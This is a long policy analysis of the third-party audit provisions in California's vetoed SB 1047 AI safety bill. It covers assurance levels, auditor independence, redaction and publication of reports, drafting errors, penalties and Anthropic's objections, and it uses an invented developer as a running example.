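- Limited assurance takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests a particular system from the outside and sees a small amount of internal information.
- Moderate assurance takes months. The auditor interviews staff across the company, reads decision records, has partial access to the inner workings of its models and repeats a sample of its tests.
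- High assurance involves an engagement of several years, full access to the models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- Very high assurance involves continuous checks designed to detect active deception.

According to the paper, audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect deception. Audits at the two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. The first SB 1047 audits would therefore probably have caught an incomplete test record or a late report, but not a developer that had carefully falsified its files.

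SB 1047 did not specify a level of assurance. It required an assessment of internal controls that resembled the company-wide work of a moderate-assurance audit, but it did not guarantee the interviews or model access that such an audit relies on. It also did not require the auditor to describe its methods or the limits of its work. Two developers could have received equally clean reports, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after six months of interviews and repeated tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports state their scope and level of assurance, which would show readers this difference.

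Even a thorough auditor depends on what employees are willing to say. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, or have a financial interest in the company's success. SB 1047's whistleblower section protected employees who reported concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, but it did not mention those who spoke to an auditor. Their paper also cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so some of the benefit might have come before the auditor arrived. For instance, the invented company's testing team might have completed its records because it knew that someone would read them.

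A yearly audit would also have gone out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies constantly change their models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. If the invented company had given its model the ability to control other computers in December 2026, just after the auditor signed the report, its duties as a developer would have applied to the new version immediately, but an outside auditor might not have examined that version until late 2027.

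## Who would have set the standards for auditors?

The enrolled text left GovOps to settle some basic questions about the audits, including what made an auditor independent. The agency's deadline was a year after the audits were to begin.

### GovOps's power over audits

The bill would have added section 11547.6(e) to the Government Code, requiring GovOps to issue "binding auditing requirements" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the auditing process. The bill did not explain these four aims, and they could conflict. For example, longer audits with more interviews would probably find more problems, but developers could have objected that they were inefficient.

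GovOps would have had to take into account relevant standards from federal or state law and from self-regulatory or standards-setting bodies. It would also have had to consider the views of academics, industry, government entities and the open-source community, but it could still have set different standards.

GovOps's rules for auditors would have had to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST in 2023. GovOps could have added requirements beyond the federal guidance, but it could not have contradicted it.

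By the same date, GovOps also had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The guidance could include more specific versions of the developers' own duties, which would have helped auditors decide what reasonable care involved. But developers only had to "consider" it. GovOps would therefore have had binding power over how auditors worked, but could only have advised on the standard they applied to developers.

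The yearly schedule replaced a slower one in the July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, under which the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed its guidance every 24 months. Annual rules could have kept up better with changes in AI testing, but an audit might have begun under one set of rules and finished under another, and the bill did not address that. GovOps could presumably have reissued the same rules in a year when little had changed.

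The bill provided no money for this work. The section on CalCompute would have taken effect only once a state budget funded it, but section 11547.6 had no such condition, so GovOps would have had to issue the rules even without funding.

### The Board of Frontier Models

The Board would have had nine members from 1 January 2026:

- The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
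- The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members, for whom the bill required no particular background.

The three expert seats, added in August, suited the Board's other work, which was to approve the computing thresholds and the guidance on dangerous capabilities. No seat was reserved for someone with auditing experience, although the Senate Rules Committee could have chosen such a person.

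Calvin wrote that the Board would "oversee" GovOps's work under the bill. The enrolled text gave the Board the narrower power to approve regulations and guidance before they took effect. The Board could have rejected weak audit rules but could not have written better ones. The bill included no deadline for the Board's decision, no vote threshold for approval, and no process for resolving disagreements between the Board and GovOps.

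The governor would have had strong influence over both the Board and GovOps in any such disagreement. He would have appointed a majority of the Board and could have appointed its executive officer, and governors appoint the secretary who runs GovOps. Newsom, who vetoed the bill, would have been in office for the Board's entire first year.

An amendment on 22 August, six days before the Assembly vote, added conflict-of-interest rules for board members. The rules required members to be free of direct and indirect outside influence and barred them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. Members could not do other work, paid or unpaid, that was incompatible with their duties. They also could not have a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board", when appointed or during their term.

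These rules would have kept out current employees of the largest AI companies, because a salary is a financial interest. Read literally, they would also have kept out anyone who owned shares in such a company. The industry member would probably have come from a firm too small to train a covered model. But the rules did not cover past or future jobs, so a member could have sold any shares, left a developer just before joining the Board, and returned to it afterwards.

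The bill was less clear on whether a Board member could have had a stake in an auditing firm. GovOps would have regulated auditors through rules that the Board approved, so an auditing firm would arguably have been "subject to regulation by the board", but this provision did not mention auditors.

The ban on taking instructions was also in tension with the terms of appointment. Members could have served for up to eight consecutive years, but only "at the pleasure" of whoever had appointed them. A governor could not have given appointees orders but could have replaced them over their votes.

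### The first year of audits

If SB 1047 had been signed in September 2024, it would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and GovOps could have spent that year drafting audit rules. But the Board would have had no members until 1 January 2026, the day the audit requirement began, so no rule could have taken effect before then.

Some delay after that date was likely. California agencies normally have to give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation and then send it to the state's Office of Administrative Law for review, and the bill did not exempt GovOps. With a finished draft and a full Board, GovOps might have had rules in force by the middle of 2026. If it had used all the time the bill allowed, every audit in 2026 could have taken place without rules. The bill had no penalty or fallback for a missed deadline, so the gap could have lasted longer.

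During the gap, the standard would have been that a developer must hire an auditor who "conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors". The August amendments kept this wording from the July version but dropped the Division's guidance on it, so no state body was responsible for explaining what best practices were.

The phrase also placed the duty on the developer, who would have had to choose an auditor that worked this way. Auditors themselves would have had to follow the GovOps regulations, which might not have existed yet in 2026. A careless auditor that year would still have had to produce a report with the four required parts and avoid knowing misrepresentations. But if the auditor's methods were poor, the developer would have broken the rule by hiring that auditor.

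### What auditors could have used as best practices

General auditing standards were well established by 2024, and California law had already named some of them. The California Legislature's *AB 539* (2009) stated the intent that the state's own audit bureau be independent enough to follow the *Government Auditing Standards*, published by the head of the federal government's audit office, and the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. SB 1047 did not name either set of standards.

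Both require auditors to be independent of the organisation they examine, to have the necessary skills, and to collect and document enough evidence for their conclusions. The AICPA's standards also cover reports on whether an organisation has complied with specified requirements, which is close to what SB 1047 asked for. But accountants may take on such work only if the criteria are suitable, which includes allowing reasonably consistent measurement. The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents would easily have met that test, but an accountant might well have declined to give an opinion on whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

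Existing standards for managing AI could also have helped an auditor assess a developer's internal controls. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations should manage their AI systems, followed that December. Neither focuses on catastrophic harm, and neither includes a method for checking compliance with section 22603.

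In the hypothetical September 2026 audit, the specialist examined the records of three of the company's six safety tests. General auditing practice would have allowed a sample but would not have settled whether three tests were enough when one flawed test could hide a serious danger. GovOps could have required auditors to examine all six.

### What the bill left undefined

The bill defined fifteen terms, including "fine-tuning" and "computing cluster", but not "auditor" or "independent". In ordinary usage, a "third-party" auditor could not be the developer or one of its employees. The word "independent" must have added something, but the bill did not specify what.

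Suppose the invented company had paid a consulting firm to design its virus test in 2025, then hired the same firm as its auditor in 2026. As a separate business, the firm would be a third party in the ordinary sense. But it would be judging its own work, which the *Government Auditing Standards* treat as a threat to independence, and it might hope for more consulting contracts. A court might have decided that such an audit was not independent. Until GovOps issued its rules, the company could have argued that nothing in the bill prohibited hiring the firm.

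The bill barred Board members from having a financial interest in a developer, but it had no equivalent rule for the auditor a developer would pay to examine its files.

GovOps could have filled most of these gaps, because its power to ensure independence and effectiveness was broad.

| Question | Enrolled text | Could GovOps have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is independent of the developer?** | "Third-party" and "independent", with no definition | Yes |
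| **Could the auditor do other work for the same client?** | No rule | Yes, as a condition of independence |
| **How would the auditor be paid?** | No rule | It could probably have banned fees that depended on the result, but setting prices would have been harder to justify |
| **What skills did the auditor need?** | No rule beyond best practices | Probably, as a condition of effective audits |
| **How thorough must the audit be, and when is the report due?** | No minimum and no deadline | Yes, by binding the auditor |
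| **Did the auditor need a licence or accreditation?** | No | Doubtful |

GovOps could have borrowed independence rules from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law of 2002, bars the auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services, such as bookkeeping. It also requires the partners who lead an audit to hand it over after five years, so that they do not grow too close to the client. GovOps would have had to take into account any federal standards it considered relevant, and these rules were obvious candidates.

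GovOps might also have tried to give auditors access to staff and models, which the enrolled text did not guarantee. Because GovOps's rules applied to "audits", it is uncertain whether they could have placed new duties directly on developers. But GovOps could have achieved much the same result indirectly by forbidding auditors to sign a report unless they had interviewed staff. A developer that refused interviews could not then have gotten a valid report.

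Accreditation is the hardest case. The bill gave GovOps power over audits but did not mention approving auditors. The legislature had also removed an accreditation scheme in July, which a court could have read as a decision not to have one. But the bill required courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. As a compromise, GovOps might have required the lead auditor to hold an existing qualification from a professional body.

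Lawmakers returned to the question the following year. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, describes a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and others that would have GovOps enrol AI auditors and would set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. The bill's text (California Legislature, 2025) gave GovOps until 1 January 2027 to open enrolment on its website, set fees to cover its costs, and create a way for people to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. SB 1047 did not expressly give the agency these powers or funds. The later bill is only weak evidence of what SB 1047 allowed, but it suggests that the legislators behind it thought GovOps needed explicit authority to keep a register of auditors.

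### The wrong cross-reference

Section 22603(e)(2) cites subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 instead of (e), so the bill, taken literally, required auditors to follow the rules on computing thresholds.

No published version of the bill explains the wrong subdivision letter. The July audit clause did not refer to section 11547.6. At that time, subdivision (d) of that section created the Frontier Model Division, and the Division's audit guidance was already in subdivision (e).

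The 22 August amendments do not explain the error either. The California Legislature's marked-up copy shows that they renumbered the Board's seats, but only within subdivision (c), and the later subdivisions kept their letters. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists no version published between 3 July and 19 August. The error probably arose in an unpublished draft from those weeks, perhaps one that put the audit rules under (d).

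The clause on auditors' penalties contains a similar mistake. It refers to paragraph (6) of the audit rule, which requires the developer to publish the report, but the drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation by the auditor. Both references are off by one, which suggests that the drafters reorganised the text late and did not update every reference.

The drafting error involving subdivision (d) would probably have made little practical difference. Subdivision (e) correctly identified the audits it covered and called its requirements binding, and the penalty clause referred to GovOps regulations under section 11547.6 as a whole. Courts can correct an obvious drafting error when the intended meaning is clear, and the legislature could have fixed this one with a short amendment. Until then, an auditor accused of breaking the rules could have tried a technical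 argument based on the error.

### The federal guidance after the veto

When the legislature passed SB 1047, the U.S. AI Safety Institute was less than a year old. In July 2024 it published draft guidance on managing the risk of people misusing powerful AI models, and it issued a second draft in January 2025. The drafts recommend steps for AI developers, such as measuring the risk of misuse before releasing a model. They would have helped an auditor judge a safety and security protocol, but they do not cover how to carry out an audit.

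In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department said the center would be industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research and would help develop voluntary standards. The institute would therefore have had a different name from the one in the bill when GovOps was writing its first audit rules. GovOps would probably have treated the center as the institute's successor, though the bill did not provide for a change of name.

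NIST's own guidance, including its 2023 framework, would still have applied. But neither that framework nor the institute's drafts set detailed rules for audits of this kind, so the consistency requirement would have constrained GovOps very little at first, and the agency would have had to work out most of the rules itself. If the new center had later published guidance on auditing, California's rules could have been stricter, as long as an auditor could comply with both.

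## Would the audit reports have been made public?

Section 22603(e)(6) of the California Legislature's enrolled text required each developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of its auditor's report and send that copy to the attorney general, who could obtain the full report on request. The bill did not specify where the report had to appear. The law firm Pillsbury (2024), writing while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, presumed that developers would use their own websites.

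### What a developer could remove

A developer could remove a passage only if this was "reasonably necessary" to protect one of the following:

- public safety;
- trade secrets, as defined in California's Civil Code;
- information that is confidential under state or federal law.

The Civil Code treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A developer's technique for drawing out a model's full abilities could meet that definition. A developer might also have claimed that its failures were trade secrets because competitors could exploit them, but a court would probably have been sceptical, since the bill required the report to list violations. The confidentiality ground would have covered classified information, for example, but probably not a promise of secrecy to a supplier, because it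 referred to laws, not contracts.

The test applied to each redaction, so a developer could not have withheld a whole chapter because one page was dangerous. Suppose the company in the earlier invented example updates its model in May 2027, and that year's audit report contains this finding:

> The protocol requires the company to repeat its virus test before every major update, with at least 40 participants. Before the May update, the company tested 22. Those who used the model scored 13 percentage points higher than those who used only the internet, above the protocol's limit of 10. Most of the difference came from questions about one laboratory step. The company released the update the next day. An appendix names the step, reproduces the questions and prompts, and lists the participants.

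| Part of the finding | Could the company have removed it? |
|---|---|
| **The laboratory step and the test questions** | Yes, for public safety, because they show where the model would most help someone making a virus |
| **The prompts** | Probably, as a trade secret if they were valuable and the company had kept them secret, or for public safety |
| **The participants' names** | Yes, if privacy law protected them |
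| **The 13-point result** | Arguable |
| **The use of 22 participants instead of 40** | No |
| **The release despite a result above the limit** | No |

The company might argue that attackers could learn from the 13-point figure that the model was worth trying. But the figure contains no instructions, and without it readers could not tell whether the company had missed its limit narrowly or by a wide margin. A company determined to hide the finding could also remove the sentence about the limit, arguing that any admission of danger attracts attackers. The "reasonably necessary" test should have ruled that out, but someone would have had to notice the removal to enforce it.

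### Who would have checked the redactions

The developer would have chosen what to redact, without needing approval before publication or having to explain its choices. The attorney general could have compared the published copy with the full report, but only after requesting the full report.

Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, wrote that auditing would "help ensure that companies use redactions appropriately". His argument is convincing for the safety and security protocol, which the developer would also have had to publish in redacted form. An auditor with the unredacted protocol could have seen what the developer had removed and reported any improper redaction as a violation.

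This check works less well for the audit report itself, because the developer would have redacted the report after the auditor signed it. The next year's auditor could have checked those redactions, since publishing the report properly was one of the duties in section 22603. In the hypothetical case, an improper redaction in the 2027 report might have gone unnoticed until the 2028 audit. GovOps could perhaps have closed this gap by requiring auditors to review the redacted copy before finishing their work.

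An auditor who objected to the published copy might have been able to go to the attorney general. The bill's whistleblower section protected employees who reported violations of section 22603, and it defined "employee" to include contractors involved in assessing the risk of critical harm. It is unclear whether that covered outside auditors, because the bill took its definition of "contractor" from another part of the Labor Code.

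The bill also set no deadline for publishing the audit report, though it gave developers 30 days to publish a materially changed protocol. A court might have expected publication within a reasonable time, but a company with a bad report could have waited until the findings would get less attention, or until a new model made them look out of date. The bill didn't specify how long the report had to stay online.

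### The public records exemption

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request records that state and local agencies hold. A report in a company's own files is outside the Act, but a copy sent to the attorney general would normally become a public record. Section 22603(e)(6)(C) therefore exempted from the Act any audit report that the attorney general received under the bill.

The exemption made almost no difference for the redacted copy, because the developer had to publish it anyway. It mattered for the full report. Without it, a journalist or competitor could have asked the attorney general for the passages the developer had removed, and the office would have needed another legal ground to refuse.

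California's constitution requires the legislature to justify a law that limits public access to official records. Section 8 of the bill justified the limit by stating that unredacted protocols and audit reports might contain "corporate proprietary information", or information about the models that "could threaten public safety if disclosed". These concerns closely match the grounds for redaction.

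Exemptions in the California Public Records Act generally let an agency withhold a requested record but do not forbid its release. It is less clear whether the attorney general could have published a passage that a developer had wrongly removed from its audit report. The bill expressly allowed the attorney general to publish a whistleblower complaint, or a summary of one, in the public interest after removing confidential or dangerous details, but the audit rule had no similar clause.

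The exemption covered protocols and audit reports but not the yearly statements of compliance, which had to assess the critical harms a model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Anyone could have requested those statements, although the attorney general might have withheld them under other exemptions, such as the one for investigative files.

### Why some accounts leave out publication

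Section 22603 of the bill included a duty to publish audit reports, but the Legislative Counsel's digest, the summary at the head of the bill, omits it. On audit reports, the digest covers the duty to keep an unredacted copy, the attorney general's access and the public records exemption, so someone who read it alone could reasonably conclude that the reports would have been secret. The operative text in section 22603 is the better authority because the digest is not part of the law.

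CalMatters' Digital Democracy site repeats the omission by reproducing the digest on its page about the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reports that developers would have provided audits to the attorney general's office "upon request", which is true of the full report but leaves out the published one. Pillsbury's account includes both.

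### How long the full report had to be kept

Section 22603(e)(5) required the developer to keep an unredacted copy of each report for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. If the invented company withdrew its model on 31 December 2028, it would have had to keep its 2026, 2027 and 2028 reports until 31 December 2033.

The developer also had to keep the unredacted protocol, with the dates of its revisions, and its records of pre-release tests for the same period. If someone used a copy of the model to cause harm in 2032, investigators could have found out whether an auditor had warned about the weakness and whether the company had changed its protocol afterwards. But the audit rule required only that the developer keep the report, not that auditors keep their notes and evidence.

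The rule is harder to apply in some other cases:

- If a company publishes a model's weights, others may keep offering copies after it stops. The model would arguably remain available to the public, and the five years might never begin.
- One audit might cover several models. The company would then have had to keep the report until five years after it withdrew the last of them.
- A company might train a model and never release it. The duties before training would still have applied, but the retention period had no clear starting point.

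### Arguments for and against publication

The case for publishing the audit reports grew stronger when the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Under the July text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the division would have published summarised findings from developers' submissions. A regulator that had read the full reports could have compared companies and explained which problems were serious. The enrolled text would have given the public more detail, but the companies would have decided what to leave out. Since the attorney general would have had no duty to review the reports, publication would at least have given researchers, journalists and customers a chance to do so.

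Publication would also have helped courts apply the bill's standard of reasonable care, under which they could compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. Published protocols and audits would have shown what other companies planned to do and how well they had done it. Employees could have compared the report with what they knew and told the attorney general about anything it concealed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who opposed the bill, praised its public reporting in a letter.

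Pillsbury warned that so much public reporting might have a chilling effect on some AI developers, and noted that Newsom had raised the same possibility on 17 September, though he was discussing the bill as a whole. The firm did not explain how publication would discourage developers. Because the bill protected trade secrets, the more likely deterrents were legal and reputational risks. A published list of violations would have been useful to anyone preparing a lawsuit. But a company willing to spend over $100 million on training one model would be unlikely to abandon it for this reason alone.

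A more serious worry is that publication could have made the reports less informative. Staff might have been more guarded with an auditor whose findings would appear online, and lawyers might have pressed for milder wording. A careful auditor would also have tended to find more violations than a careless one, and the bill did not require a verdict showing how serious they were overall. A company with a better audit could therefore have looked worse in public, which would have given developers a reason to choose lenient auditors.

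As a compromise, the board that inspects financial audit firms under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act publishes its reports but withholds criticisms of a firm's quality controls for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time. SB 1047 had no such grace period, so a developer that corrected a violation the day after the audit would still have had to publish the finding, though it could have published its response alongside.

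Security is a weaker objection to publishing the reports, because the bill allowed redactions to protect public safety. But an attacker might still learn where to look from a report with all the details of a company's cybersecurity removed.

### What companies have published since the veto

SB 53, the milder law that California enacted in 2025, also requires large developers to publish documents, but different ones. According to the law firm Sidley, they must publish a framework on their websites that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The framework resembles SB 1047's published protocol, but SB 53 does not require an outsider to report on whether the company followed it. Developers must also, according to Sidley, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk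 from using their models internally.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A company that removes information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. In the invented case, the company would have had to write that it had removed one laboratory step and a set of test questions because they could help someone make a virus. Readers would then know that the company had not removed the number of participants.

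AI companies also publish system cards, which accompany new models and mainly report evaluations of their abilities and risks. A system card might give the result of a virus test, but readers usually have to trust that the company ran the test as its own policy required.

Anthropic's public list of four lapses is closer to what an SB 1047 report would have contained, because in it Anthropic admits specific failures to follow a safety policy. But Anthropic chose what to put on the list. In an SB 1047 report, an outside auditor would have decided the findings, although the company could still have redacted them.

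Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviews for some redacted risk reports, so someone independent can examine the reasoning that readers cannot see. This addresses a problem that SB 1047 left open, but the policy is voluntary and Anthropic can change it. Illinois made outside audits a legal requirement in 2026, and its law also requires a redacted report.

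## What would have happened if an audit found a violation?

Under the enrolled text, a developer would have faced legal consequences for a violation found in an audit only if the attorney general sued. Large penalties would also have required that the violation had harmed someone or was about to. The auditor could not have fined the company or stopped a release, and the company would not have had to follow the auditor's advice.

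### After the auditor signed the report

The bill required the auditor to include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance in the audit report, but it did not require the developer to adopt them. Anthropic (2024) noted this in its 21 August letter to Governor Newsom.

A developer that rejected its auditor's recommendations would still have had to comply with the duty it had broken. If the company in the hypothetical September 2026 audit had rejected both recommendations, it would have remained in breach of section 22603(b)(2) until its record of the power-grid test was detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the test. If it had not fixed the record by the 2027 audit, the auditor could have listed the same violation again.

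The company's annual statement of compliance would have made a finding harder to ignore. The officer who signed it would have had to describe the materials they had reviewed and give contact details for any third party they had relied on to validate compliance, including the auditor. If the officer had signed a clean statement after an audit found violations, the attorney general would have had two contradictory documents. Calvin wrote that the statements conformed with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, which suggests that a deliberate lie could have had consequences outside SB 1047.

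### What the attorney general could have sought

Section 22606 allowed, but did not require, the attorney general to sue over any violation of the bill. The bill gave private individuals no express right to sue, except for employees harmed by breaches of the whistleblower rules.

To win a civil penalty from a developer for breaking a safety duty, the attorney general would have had to show that the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The invented company, which spent $150 million, would have faced up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one.

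This condition was much easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm, because one injured person would have been enough. Theft also counted, so the attorney general might have sought a penalty if poor cybersecurity had let someone steal a model's weights, even if the thief never used them.

But the violation itself had to cause the harm or pose an imminent threat. The invented company was 30 hours late in reporting the copied weights, and the state would have struggled to penalise that delay unless the delay had given someone the chance to take or use the weights.

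The bill did not define a first violation. A private auditor's finding probably would not have counted as a violation, because no court would have reviewed it. A company with three years of bad audit reports might therefore still have faced the 10 percent limit for a first violation, though the attorney general could have argued that several breaches proved in one lawsuit were separate violations.

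The bill did not require harm for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Section 22606(a)(4) listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without mentioning harm. Anthropic's August letter also says that the attorney general could enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reports that after the August amendments the state could seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, but the enrolled text has no such limit.

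A court might have refused to grant an injunction. Calvin pointed out that California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and called the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The state might have met that bar more easily than a private plaintiff. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for one, and will probably win its case, courts presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

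### A developer that hired no auditor

Section 22603 would have required the audit, so a developer that didn't hire an auditor would have broken the law. This account is based on a reading of the enrolled text, which no court has interpreted.

The attorney general almost certainly could not have obtained the large penalties for a missing audit, because it would not have injured anyone directly and would have been hard to call an imminent threat. The bill's smaller penalties did not depend on harm, but they applied only to operators of computing clusters and to auditors. This reading matches Calvin's summary, in which developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

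The attorney general could still have asked a court to declare that the developer had broken the law and to order it to hire an auditor. The developer might have argued that missing paperwork threatens nobody with irreparable injury, and the state might have answered that an audit exists to find dangers before they injure anyone. If the state had won and the developer had ignored the order, the court could have held it in contempt and fined it. The court could also have made the developer pay the attorney general's legal fees. This would have taken time, and the developer could have ended the dispute by hiring an auditor shortly before the hearing.

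The state might also have used other laws, which SB 1047 left in force. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general and local prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a missing audit counted as a single violation, that penalty would have been negligible for a company that had spent more than $100 million training a model.

A missing report would at least have been easy to notice, since every developer had to publish one. But the bill set no deadline for the report, so outsiders could not have told at first whether an audit was late or had never begun.

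### The report as evidence after a disaster

Past audit reports would have mattered far more if a model had later helped to cause a disaster. The state would have had to argue about whether the developer took reasonable care, using the four factors in section 22606(b). An audit is not one of those factors, but a report would have contained evidence on at least two: how faithfully the developer followed its protocol, and how rigorously it investigated and documented the risks.

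Suppose attackers use the invented company's model in 2028 to cut off a city's power, and people die. The attorney general obtains the unredacted 2026 report, which shows that the company knew its power-grid test was poorly documented and that the executive who approved the release had seen only a summary. If the company did nothing about this, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness. Because the company would have known of a danger and disregarded it, the report might also support punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, oppression or fraud.

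The state would still have to connect the violation to the deaths, perhaps by showing that a properly documented test would have revealed what the model could do and that a careful company would then have withheld it. The report could also help the company if its staff had repeated the test within weeks of the audit, kept full records and found nothing alarming, because the company would then have dated evidence that it took the warning seriously.

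Injured people could also have sued under ordinary negligence law. The Recorder's commentary warned that published findings could make customers, investors and partners lose trust in a developer, and that documented noncompliance could lead to more scrutiny or lawsuits. For violations that had harmed nobody, these would probably have been the main consequences of a bad audit.

### Penalties for auditors

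Section 22603(e)(7) forbade an auditor to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the report, so an auditor who carelessly overlooked a missing test would not have violated it. An auditor who noticed the missing test but left it out of the report to please the client probably would have, and would also have broken the requirement to report any violations they had identified.

Section 22606(a)(3) set the penalties for auditors but cited paragraph (6) of the audit rule instead of paragraph (7), the drafting slip mentioned earlier. Read literally, it penalised auditors for failing to publish the report, which only developers had to do.

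The mistake would have made little difference. The same clause also covered any auditor who broke another part of the audit rule, or GovOps's regulations, "intentionally or with reckless disregard". The ban on misrepresentation is part of that rule, so an auditor who knowingly misled readers would have been liable whichever paragraph the clause named.

The size of the penalty is less certain. The clause allowed up to $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", the section on computing clusters, up to $100,000 for any subsequent violation, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. It gave no figure for an auditor's first violation. A court could have concluded that it carried no penalty, or that only the $10 million cap applied. Most likely the court would have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors as well, since the legislature had put them in the same clause as the cluster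 operators. On that reading, an auditor would have reached the cap only after about a hundred related violations.

| Who broke the rule | Civil penalty without harm or an imminent threat? | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer that broke a safety duty** | No | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent |
| **Developer that hired no auditor** | No | The same, if the missing audit had caused harm |
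| **Auditor who knowingly misled readers** | Yes | Probably $50,000, then $100,000, with a $10 million cap |
| **Auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke GovOps's rules** | Yes | The same |
| **Auditor who was merely careless** | No | None |

Before any harm occurred, only auditors would have faced civil penalties connected with the audit rule. A $50,000 penalty would have been small compared with the fees a very rich client could offer, so the bill relied heavily on auditors' concern for their reputations. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction against a dishonest auditor, perhaps one barring the firm from further audits under the bill.

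The following year's bill to enrol AI auditors, AB 1405, included the same ban on knowing material misrepresentation, according to the California Assembly's analysis. It also included a duty to keep documentation for at least ten years, which could help investigators prove a misrepresentation long after the audit.

### Anthropic's case against pre-harm enforcement

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state against a developer before any harm has occurred. Anthropic (2024) objected to it in a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill then still included the Frontier Model Division, and the company understood it to allow large penalties without any harm. The company offered to support the bill if the legislature adopted all the amendments Anthropic proposed.

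Anthropic argued that the state should not enforce safety standards before anyone knew which ones worked. It said such enforcement might suit a mature industry, but finding the best practices in AI safety still required original research. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months writing its own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities. If the legislature or a regulator guessed wrongly about what prevents catastrophes, companies would have to follow burdensome rules that did not help. Anthropic also feared that the Division, which had no first-hand experience of building frontier models, would use its broad powers unpredictably.

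The company proposed deterrence instead. Developers that spent over $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not control its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

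Anthropic defended this shared liability by contrasting AI models with laptops. Courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its product to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically prevent it. But developers can in principle train a model to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic argued that they should have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

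An advantage of deterrence is that developers know their own technology better than regulators do. Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion contributed to a disaster that caused $200 billion of damage, it could pay for at most 5 percent of the damage, so the threat of liability would be too weak to make the company as careful as it should be. Compensation also cannot undo mass deaths. Both limits are reasons to check safeguards in advance, as the audits would have done.

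The July letter did not mention audits, although the bill already required them from 2028. Audits would have fit the letter's proposal quite well. Before the state could act against a company that had not implemented its protocol, or had lied about following it, someone would have had to find out, and a compliance audit is one way to do that.

The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They abolished the Division, limited the large penalties to harm or imminent threats, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. The enrolled text seems to have been even milder on penalties than Anthropic's proposal, because a developer that never wrote a protocol would have faced no civil penalty until that failure caused harm or an imminent threat. But it was stricter on injunctions, which the attorney general could have sought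 over any violation.

### Did the audits preserve pre-harm enforcement?

In the August letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic told Newsom that some "concerning aspects of pre-harm enforcement" survived in the audits and in GovOps's powers. GovOps could only advise developers on reasonable care, but its rules for the mandatory audits were binding, and auditors had to measure reasonable care under them. GovOps might therefore have gained some control, through the auditors, over what counted as reasonable care. Anthropic's "best understanding" was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but the ambiguous wording worried the company.

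Suppose GovOps publishes guidance that recommends a limit of 5 percentage points on the virus test, where the invented company's protocol allows 10. The company considers the guidance, as the bill requires, but keeps its own limit. GovOps then orders auditors to report any departure from its guidance as a failure of reasonable care. The auditor complies, the company has to publish the finding, and the attorney general cites it in a lawsuit to stop the model's release.

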